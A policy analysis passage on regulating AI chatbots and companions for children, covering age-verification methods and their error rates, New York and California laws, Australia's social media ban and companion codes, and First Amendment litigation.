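The simplest method is self-declaration, in which the company asks for a birth date and accepts the answer. It requires no sensitive data, but a child can get past it by typing a different year. eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), a report from Australia's online safety regulator, found that when a child entered an under-16 birth date, some social media platforms blocked her for only a few hours, so she could enter an earlier one the next day. Self-declaration is more reliable when a user claims to be a child,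 because few adults would want the restricted version of a chatbot.

Identity documents give the most certainty about a user's age. The company, or a specialist firm it hires, reads the birth date from a passport or driving licence and may compare the photograph with the user's face. A bank can also confirm a customer's age. These checks exclude people who have no documents, and they can't show who uses the account afterwards.

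Facial age estimation needs no documents. The user takes a selfie, and software trained on photographs of people of known ages estimates their age. The British government's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (DSIT, 2026) describes it as the most widely used statistical method and examines gaps in the facial images available for training and testing it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age-estimation software. In its first round, in 2024, one child-safety test covered ages 13 to 16. The best product was wrong by 2.5 years on average and the worst by 5.2 years, Biometric Update reports. Even with the best product, many 14-year-olds would pass as 16.

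NIST also runs a "Challenge 25" test, similar to a shop's policy of asking anyone who looks under 25 for identification. A false positive occurs when the software judges someone underage to be at least 25. In one part of the 2024 test, false positive rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that a later update put the lowest rate at 1.7%, give or take a percentage point. Setting the threshold at 25 prevents most minors from passing, but many 20-year-olds will have to prove their age another way.

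An Australian government trial similarly found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, and very few wrong decisions well outside it, according to Biometric Update. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, disputes this. Based on a preliminary re-analysis of the trial's data, it claims that one recommended system would treat more than 40% of 10-year-olds as over 16. Because the group opposes such checks, its figure needs independent confirmation. A regulator could easily check it by testing the system on 10-year-olds before approving it.

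Allowing repeated attempts makes any face scan less effective. Suppose a scan wrongly passes a 15-year-old 20% of the time. If each attempt were independent, she would have a 67% chance of passing within five attempts and 89% within ten. Real attempts are not fully independent, because her face stays the same, but she can change the lighting or her make-up. eSafety found platforms that allowed ten or more attempts, although good practice is no more than five.

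Companies can also infer age from behaviour. *Part E* of the Australian Age Assurance Technology Trial's report lists school year, transaction history and patterns of device use among the possible clues. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Social media ban* that Meta scans posts and profiles for signs such as birthday parties and school grades. A chatbot company has richer material, since a user who mentions her Year 8 teacher is probably about 13. But a father helping with homework may ask the same questions as his daughter, and the company has to analyse private conversations to find the clues. eSafety also found that some platforms' models seemed to take months to identify a likely child with confidence.

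Finally, a phone or app store can send an app the user's age range. Apple offers such a signal, and Meta argues that every platform should rely on one from the app store or operating system. Families would then not have to prove a child's age to each company. However, the signal is wrong if the child is using her mother's tablet, and it may not reach a chatbot that she opens in a web browser. eSafety noticed that some platforms had not adopted Apple's signal, even though they had spent years urging app stores to do more about age.

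Since each method fails in a different way, eSafety recommends using several in sequence. A user who says she is 19 but writes like a 13-year-old would have to scan her face and, if the estimate was close to the age limit, confirm her age through a bank or with an identity document. But some platforms responded to a parent's report by asking the child to repeat the face scan she had already passed.

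### What the errors mean for a million users

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100,000 are minors, and its age check misses 5% of minors and wrongly flags 8% of adults. The error rates are invented, but the proportion of minors is plausible, since fewer than 10% of Character.AI's users said they were under 18.

| | Minors | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100,000 | 900,000 |
| Pass as adults | 5,000 | 828,000 |
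| Flagged as minors | 95,000 | 72,000 |

The check catches most minors, but 43% of the people it flags are adults, because adults outnumber minors nine to one. If only 2% of users were minors, about 80% of those flagged would be adults. For this reason, the Age Check Certification Scheme, which ran the Australian trial, considers a false positive rate inadequate on its own and recommends that companies also report how often a positive result is correct.

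A company can let fewer minors pass by wrongly flagging more adults, or the reverse. With a threshold of 25 and the best false positive rate from NIST's test, about 1,700 of the 100,000 minors would pass. But if 15% of the adults were under 25 and the software flagged them all, 135,000 adults would have to show a document or accept the children's version. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the check restricts. A few thousand minors getting past a check on sexual role-play matters more than the same number getting past a check on push notifications.

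### What New York and California require

In February 2026, the age-check industry's trade body, AVPA (2026), found that no US state required companies to check every user's age before giving access to AI. New York's new law comes closer, because a company must check that a user is an adult before offering the restricted features.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) sets the standard for age checks until the attorney general's detailed rules are in force. A company must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. It may accept a self-declaration only from someone who says she is a minor. It must use the information only to check age, and must delete it immediately afterward unless another law requires the company to keep it.

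These rules protect adults less than they appear to. A face scan meets the requirement because it needs no government document, even if the company could recognise the face. An age-check firm can also know who the user is, as long as the chatbot company doesn't. The rules are also fairly lenient towards companies, because the law counts a user as a minor only if the company has "actual knowledge" that she is one. If the 5,000 minors in the example passed a check that met the standard, the company could apparently treat them as adults without breaking the law.

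California lets companies skip age checks if they apply the child protections to everyone. New York's law appears to allow this too, since it requires a check only before a company provides the restricted features. This is probably the best solution for a maths tutoring app, because adults lose little and nobody has to upload a passport. But a companion app whose adult customers pay for romance and a long memory would have to remove those features.

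### What Australia's social media ban has shown

Australia has the most experience enforcing an age limit online. Since December 10, 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Children and parents face no penalties.

The number of closed accounts doesn't show how many children left the platforms, because many children had several accounts and some of those were inactive. Platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts by mid-December and more than 5 million by June, according to AdNews' *Penalties doubled for breaches of social media age ban* (2026). Meta (2026) reports that it accounted for more than 750,000 of these, most of which it closed before the law took effect.

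Surveys of children give a better idea. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares answers that 803 children aged 10 to 15 gave before the ban and about three months after it began.

| | Before | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Had an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
| Used messaging apps at least daily | 40.5% | 52.3% |
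| Played online games every day | 26.4% | 29.0% |
| Used Pinterest in the past four weeks | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Thought most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Thought children without it are missing out | 43.3% | 36.3% |

About seven in ten children who had an account before the ban still had one afterwards. The figures for use slightly understate the ban's effect, since the law covers accounts and a child may still watch YouTube without one. Other sources also report little change. A University of Newcastle study of 408 adolescents found that more than 85% of under-16s were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). Stanciuc reports that teenagers' use of TikTok fell by one percentage point, according to data published in August.

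Most children hadn't needed to get around an age check. Among those who still had an account, 50.2% said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or older. A check had got the age wrong for 18.2%. Only 7.4% had used a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country, while 10.9% had help from a parent. In the Newcastle study, between 9% and 29% of adolescents had used someone else's account, depending on the platform. Evasion would probably become more common if platforms checked ages properly, so these figures are a poor guide to how well a strictly enforced ban would work.

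Some children seem to have moved to other services. Messaging increased most, which may be an improvement if children now talk to their friends instead of watching strangers. However, the first survey took place near the end of the Australian school year and the second during term, so the time of year may explain part of the change. The children reported no significant change in how often they used AI chatbots. This slightly eases the fear that a social media ban would drive children to AI companions, but too few children lost their accounts to test that properly.

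Sleep, self-esteem, psychological distress and wellbeing stayed the same. Most children (65.4%) said the ban had not affected them, while 19.9% reported a negative effect and 11.5% a positive one. These results provide little evidence about whether leaving social media helps children, because only about 13% of the children went from having an account to having none. If losing their accounts improved those children's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, the average across all the children would rise by only 0.013, far too little for a survey of this size to detect. The survey also had no comparison group of similar children without a ban.

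Among parents whose children had used social media in the past four weeks, the share who didn't know about it rose from 23.3% before the ban to 33.3% after it. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed that the law had ended it. Either way, a mother who doesn't know that her son is on Snapchat is less likely to notice if someone there is threatening him.

eSafety considers it too early to judge the ban's outcomes and is collecting its twelve-month data in November and December 2026. Enforcement has been slow because the regulator has to prove in court that a platform failed to take reasonable steps, which is harder than showing that children are still on it. In June, the government announced that it would double the maximum penalty to A$99 million and let the regulator demand evidence from app stores and age-check firms. In October, the communications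 minister said that eSafety was preparing cases over Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, but it had not yet filed any. Australia's High Court began hearing challenges to the law itself in November.

Britain plans to copy the Australian model from spring 2027. DCMS's *Fact sheet* (2026) says many adults will not need a new check, for example because their account has been open for more than 16 years or has a credit card attached. Account age cannot exempt users of today's chatbots, because none of their accounts is nearly that old.

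### Australia's rules for AI companions

Australia doesn't ban companions for minors, but under industry codes that took effect on March 9, 2026, companies must confirm that users are at least 18 before letting a companion show them sexually explicit, highly violent or self-harm material. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* explains that companies can check ages at login or when a user requests the material.

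Checking age at the time of the request is much less intrusive than checking everyone. An adult who uses a chatbot only for recipes doesn't have to prove his age, and a 13-year-old can keep using it for French. But the rule does nothing about attachment, so Daniel, the 14-year-old, could continue his innocent romance on a companion app for as many hours as he liked, and Ella's stuffed rabbit could still tell her that it misses her.

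The regulator can direct a company to comply with the codes, and a company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The Educator's *AI assistants now used by 4 in 5 Australian children* gives a higher maximum of A$54.6 million. eSafety's first enforcement action under the codes concerned a "nudify" service (which uses AI to make fake nude images), not a companion.

Pressure from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, seems to have changed some AI companion services. In October 2025, it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI asking how they protected children, and found that none of the four had meaningful age checks. Character.AI then introduced checks in Australia and removed chat for under-18s there. It was already closing chat to minors in other countries, so the Australian notices don't fully explain the change. Chub AI withdrew from Australia,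 and Nomi only promised to do more. Chai ended free access to its companions, which will deter some children, but a payment card doesn't prove that its user is an adult.

The four companies were a manageable target. In an eSafety survey of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17, 8% had used a companion, equivalent to an estimated 200,000 children nationally, while 79% had used a companion or a general-purpose assistant. Checking ages on every chatbot would involve far more children, most of whom may only want help with homework.

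### Evasion when the product is a chatbot

The main lesson from Australia, which also applies to chatbots, is that a law achieves little if it lets companies wait for evidence that a user is a child before checking ages, because most children will keep using the service until they are checked. Legislators can fix this by requiring an age check when a user opens an account or first asks for a restricted feature, as New York does.

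Other forms of evasion will be harder to prevent, because a teenager can switch chatbots without losing touch with her friends. She can also use a VPN to reach a service like Chub AI that has withdrawn from her country.

Some teenagers won't need a company's chatbot, because several developers publish open models that anyone can download and run on a home computer. New York's law applies to whoever "provides" a companion to a user. If a 16-year-old installs a model himself and instructs it to act as his girlfriend, nobody appears to be providing it. No company can check his age, limit his hours or notice that he has written about suicide. He can also choose a version with the safety training removed. A legislature could put duties on the websites that distribute such models, but people can copy the files and share them elsewhere.

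At first, few children are likely to run a model at home, because it still takes some skill and a fairly powerful computer, and Australian children mostly used the easiest way around the ban. But if 2% of a banned companion's users switched to a home model that was ten times as harmful, together they would suffer a fifth as much harm as all its users did before. Better models that run on an ordinary phone would make switching easier. A parent who knows what is on the computer can do more for these teenagers than any law on providers.

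### What the checks cost adults

In the example, finding 95,000 minors means checking 900,000 adults, 72,000 of whom then have to prove their age again or accept a child's version. A company can store a copy of a driving licence, whereas a bartender only glances at it. Storing these copies is riskier for chatbots than for most websites because a leak could connect people's names to conversations about an affair, an illness or a wish to die.

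Good design can reduce the risk. An independent firm can check a document and send the chatbot company only the answer "over 18". If the firm doesn't learn which service requested the check, neither company can connect the person to the conversations. New York's rule on immediate deletion limits what thieves could steal later. But regulators also want proof that companies did their checks. According to Biometric Update, the Australian trial found that some age-check firms were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace how individuals had proved their age, and warned that keeping unnecessary data made privacy breaches more likely. Auditors could instead test a system with volunteers of known ages to measure its error rates without keeping a permanent record of its users.

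### Whether a leaky barrier is worth having

Supporters of age limits can reply that a law doesn't have to stop every child to be useful. Plenty of teenagers drink alcohol, but the legal age makes drinking at 13 seem unusual. The Australian survey offers some support for this argument. Children's use of social media hardly changed, but fewer children thought that most people their age used it, and the share of parents who felt pressure to go along with what other parents allowed fell from 22.6% to 17.3%. eSafety cautions that public debate and high-profile lawsuits against platforms may have contributed to these changes, and that they may not last if children keep their accounts.

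The argument is weaker for companions, because a large majority of Australian children don't have one. A law might still stop companions from becoming normal, which is probably easier than reversing a habit that most children have.

Age checks that children can evade may also leave some of them worse off. A 14-year-old who pretends to be an adult on social media sees much of what her friends see, but on a chatbot she may get sexual role-play and unlimited hours, and nobody will alert her parents in a crisis. The more a company's adult version differs from its children's version, the more dangerous it is for a child to end up in the adult one. Companies should therefore give everyone the protections that inconvenience adults little, such as referrals to a helpline and a ban on encouraging self-harm, so that children who lie about their age still have them.

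## Free speech, children's rights and the power to legislate

American courts can strike down even a well-drafted limit on children's use of chatbots. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and judges have relied on it to block many state laws on minors' use of social media. Opponents of chatbot laws are likely to challenge them on the same grounds.

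When a 15-year-old asks a chatbot to play Abraham Lincoln, her request is speech. The reply may be the company's speech, because its staff decided how the model should talk. Even if the reply is nobody's speech, she has a right to receive information. Age checks also affect adults, who may have to identify themselves before they can ask anything.

### Whether a chatbot's reply is speech

The best-known ruling on this question came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway largely refused. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words a language model strings together should count. But she let the company rely on its users'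 right to receive speech. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

The order resolves very little because it does not bind other courts and the parties settled the case in January 2026, before an appeal court could consider it.

The argument against protecting chatbot output as free speech is that speech needs a speaker who means something, and nobody at Character.AI chose the sentences that Sewell read. The argument for protection, based on the listener's rights, seems stronger. If a state forbade chatbots to tell adults about abortion, most people would call it censorship, whoever the speaker was.

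Thayer (2026), in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment*, argues that chatbots have much weaker protection than social media because they respond to individual users and are not "modern public squares". But a private letter is speech even though it has only one reader, and the lack of an audience does not weaken a child's right to look things up with a chatbot.

### The tests that courts apply

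If a law does restrict speech, its fate depends largely on which test the court uses.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The law does not restrict speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law restricts speech whatever its content, or burdens it only incidentally | An important aim, and a law that does not burden much more speech than it needs to |
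| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling aim, and the least restrictive way of achieving it |

A ban on loudspeakers after 10pm ignores content, but a ban on political loudspeakers depends on it. Few laws survive strict scrutiny.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court applied strict scrutiny to a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors, and struck it down. The Court refused to create a new category of speech that states could keep from children alone. California's studies showed at best a correlation between violent games and tiny effects, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. California argued that legislators could predict harm from conflicting studies, but the Court answered that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that "ambiguous proof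 will not suffice".

The Court was more lenient in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), which upheld a Texas law requiring pornographic websites to check ages. Minors have no constitutional right to material that is obscene for them, so the Court considered only the burden on adults. It treated that burden as incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny. The ruling helps states that want to keep sexual role-play from minors, but is less useful for defending a rule against flattery, because minors have a right to most other speech.

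### Precaution in court

*Brown* reverses the burden of proof in the strong precautionary principle. If legislators argue that children should stay away from companions until their effects on children are known, they admit that they lack the evidence that strict scrutiny requires.

Some judges would accept weaker evidence. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) concerned an Ohio law that requires parental consent before under-16s can open social media accounts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the law and lost by two votes to one. Judge Clay applied strict scrutiny and voted to uphold the law, although he accepted that much of the evidence showed only correlation. He considered it enough that the link to harm seemed "neither novel nor implausible". He also distinguished *Brown*, reasoning that Ohio was not choosing which ideas children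 could see.

Judge Ritz, who dissented, replied that in *Brown* the Supreme Court had assumed violent games were a serious problem and still rejected the law. He could not see how asking a parent once would prevent depression or lost sleep afterwards. Judge Batchelder voted with Clay, but only because NetChoice had not made the case needed to strike down the whole law. So there was no majority on whether Ohio's evidence was good enough. In *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, Calvert (2026) calls the result an unusual setback for NetChoice.

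The evidence that AI companions harm children's development is weaker than Ohio's evidence on social media, which included a natural experiment and randomised trials. A judge who reasoned like Clay might accept the companion evidence, but one who followed *Brown* closely probably would not. States have a much stronger case on sexual messages and encouragement of self-harm, because chat logs show what the products sent.

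Supporters of precaution can object that courts are poor judges of science. Justice Breyer made a similar point in his *Brown* dissent, saying he would defer to the legislature on the conflicting studies. But legislatures have a poor record too. The *Brown* majority listed earlier scares over cheap novels, films, comic books and television, like the cycle Orben describes. A sensible compromise would let legislators act on uncertain evidence when a rule takes little speech away from children, but demand better evidence when it takes away a lot.

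School rules largely avoid the free speech problem, because a district that blocks chatbots on its own laptops is choosing its teaching tools, and pupils can still use chatbots at home.

### How bans, feature limits and time limits might fare

A product ban would probably be the hardest to defend. ITIF argues that the GUARD Act would fail in court because it restricts a wide range of speech and is not content-neutral. The second claim looks right because the bill's definition of a companion depends partly on whether a chatbot shows affection or responds to emotional disclosures. Clay upheld Ohio's consent rule as a "marginal burden", whereas the GUARD Act would not let parents consent. Even the California law in *Brown* let parents buy the games for their children. Supporters would have to persuade a court that a simulated relationship is a service rather than speech, an argument that is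 more plausible for an app that sells virtual girlfriends than for ChatGPT.

Feature bans have had mixed results in court. Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked an Arkansas law against features that social media platforms know can be harmful, finding that it prohibited too much protected speech. But a judge in California refused to block SB 976, a law on addictive feeds. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judge considered personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' own interests rather than free speech. A companion's memory is also built from what the user has told it, so the same reasoning might support California's limit on memory.

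Supporters of the chatbot laws can argue more generally that the laws regulate a product's design, as a state might regulate the brakes on a car. New York's law describes everything it bans as "design features", according to Bot Mutiny, but that label is unlikely to settle whether the law regulates design or speech. One useful test is whether an inspector could tell that a company had broken a rule without reading any conversations. An inspector could do that for push notifications or a memory setting, but not for flattery or opinions. New York lets a chatbot tell Ben that many readers side with Antigone but forbids it to say that it agrees with them, and that distinction depends on content.

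Some rules about content should survive legal challenges. States may stop businesses from misleading customers, which would support a ban on chatbots claiming to be human. *Paxton* supports limits on sexual material. The case for banning chatbots from encouraging suicide is less straightforward. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down a ban on encouraging or advising suicide, though it kept the ban on assisting it. That law also protected adults, so a rule about what a company's product may send a child would be narrower and easier to justify.

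A court may block a limit on children's use of technology even when it accepts evidence of harm. Virginia limited under-16s to an hour a day on each social media platform unless a parent changed the limit. In *NetChoice v. Jones* (2026), Judge Patricia Giles of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia accepted that excessive use contributes significantly to anxiety, depression and self-harm among minors, but she blocked the law. One reason was that the time limit depended on content because it exempted news, sports and gaming sites, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026). She also held that Virginia could not cut off minors' access to protected speech until their parents overrode "a government-imposed default limit", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Rejects Virginia Bid To Enforce Social Media Time Limits*.

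California's two-hour limit on companion chatbots works in much the same way, because only a parent can extend it. The state can argue that a child who reaches the limit can still find the same information in a book or through a search engine. It may have more trouble explaining why its definition of companion chatbots leaves out those in video games.

Required notices should survive legal challenges if they state plain facts. Courts have long let governments require businesses to disclose uncontroversial information, and "you are talking to an AI" qualifies. Health warnings are riskier. A judge blocked Colorado's requirement that social media companies tell minors about health effects, according to Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Social Media Warnings for Minors Blocked by Court* (2025). A label saying that companions stunt children's social development would be even harder to defend, because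 nobody knows whether that is true.

Courts have disagreed about age checks. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, lifted a block on the state's requirement that platforms estimate children's ages (Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice’s California Internet Law Win is Partly Reversed* (2026)). In Nebraska, a judge blocked a law's age checks and parental consent rule but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor a minor's posts and messages (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)). If courts treat chatbots the same way, they might allow a law that lets Leila's mother read her conversations but block one that requires her mother's consent. Because Leila's stepfather hits her, having her conversations read could put her in more danger than needing consent would.

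### The cases still to come

Nobody appears to have challenged New York's chatbot law or California's Adam's Law in court yet. NetChoice sued New York twice in November 2026, but both suits concern social media. In one, NetChoice argues that the state's warning labels force companies to deliver the government's message (Foster, 2026, *NetChoice Sues New York*). The other concerns the SAFE for Kids Act, according to Dickerson (2026), in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*.

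One of the few rulings on a law about AI products concerns Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools. Elon Musk's company xAI asked a federal judge to block the ban and lost, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports. Mike Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, condemns the tools but considers the law far too broad. The ruling is of limited help in defending chatbot laws, because the ban protects the people in the pictures rather than protecting users from their own choices.

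States may be able to enforce a law for years before the courts decide whether it is constitutional. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce age checks and parental consent for social media, although Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In July 2026 it also refused to block a Texas law on app stores while an appeal continued, according to Inside Privacy (2026). A lower court had compared that law to making every bookshop check its customers' ages at the door.

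### Who speaks for the child

Children rarely appear in these cases. NetChoice usually claims to defend their rights as well as its members'. In the Ohio case, Judges Clay and Batchelder refused to let it represent children. Clay reasoned that companies profit from children's attention and might support a version of free speech that harms children. Judge Ritz thought the profit motive made the companies effective advocates for children's access, and Judge Giles let NetChoice represent minors in Virginia. Both views have merit, but courts don't learn what children want under either approach.

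The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children a right to be heard in matters that affect them, and their views should get more weight as they mature. It also makes a child's best interests "a primary consideration" in decisions about them, and gives children rights to privacy and to seek and receive information. Parents may guide a child in a way that suits the child's "evolving capacities", so the guidance should loosen as the child grows up. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the Convention, so it binds Britain and Australia but not American legislators.

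The Convention does not rank these rights, so both sides can cite it. A ban on romantic companions for 12-year-olds could serve their best interests. A single rule for everyone under 18 fits badly with the principle of evolving capacities, because it treats Ella, who is 9, like Leila, who is 17. Unlike the First Amendment, the Convention also requires governments to protect children from violence at home, so a government that took away Leila's chatbot would still have a duty to help her.

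The UN committee that oversees the Convention applied it to digital technology in its General Comment No. 25 (2021), after consulting 709 children in 28 countries. It wants governments to involve children in making policy and to ban companies from using emotional analytics to promote products to children. A companion that detects loneliness and then offers a paid upgrade would go against that principle. In its guidance on AI, UNICEF, the UN children's agency, asks governments and companies to protect children's safety and privacy while supporting their development. When Australia's social media ban began, UNICEF warned that age restrictions alone would not keep children safe and might push them towards less regulated services.

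### What young people told the British government

More than 116,000 people answered a British consultation on children's lives online. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), 59% of respondents aged 16 to 21 wanted restrictions on chatbots that encourage longer conversations, and 68% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. Among those who answered the full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. Respondents also valued chatbots for learning and creativity.

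These answers suggest that many young people would accept limits on design, which partly answers the objection that such limits override their wishes. But people choose whether to answer consultations, and most people aged 16 to 21 are adults whom the rules would not affect, so the figures do not show what 13-year-olds think.

The government also ran a four-week pilot on social media with about 300 teenagers. Some could use each app for only 15 minutes a day, some lost their apps, some had a curfew from 9pm to 7am, and a control group had no restrictions. Teenagers with restrictions generally reported better sleep and concentration, though some felt isolated. The curfew disrupted their social lives least.

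Britain has unevenly applied the idea that children should gain autonomy as they grow older. It plans to let 16- and 17-year-olds switch off an overnight curfew on social media, but breaks from chatbots will be mandatory for everyone under 18. A default that older teenagers can change might still protect most of them. In an experiment by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, 95% of participants kept the default safety settings, although they were using a mock platform and had less reason to change the settings than in real life.

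### Whether Washington could override the states

Congress can pre-empt state laws that survive First Amendment challenges, either by overriding them or by forbidding states to legislate on the subject at all. Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot reasonably follow fifty sets of AI rules. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. A proposed compromise would have exempted child-safety laws only if they did not unduly burden AI. It collapsed partly because critics thought that condition would defeat the exemption.

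In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to draft a bill for Congress that would override many of them. The order says the bill should not override "otherwise lawful" child-safety protections.

That exemption limits what the White House proposes to Congress, but does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law. The words "otherwise lawful" also leave the free-speech objections in place. However, an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law, and Levy reports that states have continued to legislate despite Trump's warnings.

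A federal law could also set a minimum and let states go further. The amended GUARD Act would leave state laws in place, which ITIF criticises because companies would still face different rules in different states. If Congress chose a single national standard instead, the wording of any exemption would determine which state rules survived. An exemption for laws against sexual material and self-harm would preserve the best-supported parts of New York's law but not its rules on flattery and opinions. A broader exemption for "child safety" might preserve them all, but companies would probably ask a court to decide whether the rules on flattery and opinions make children safer.
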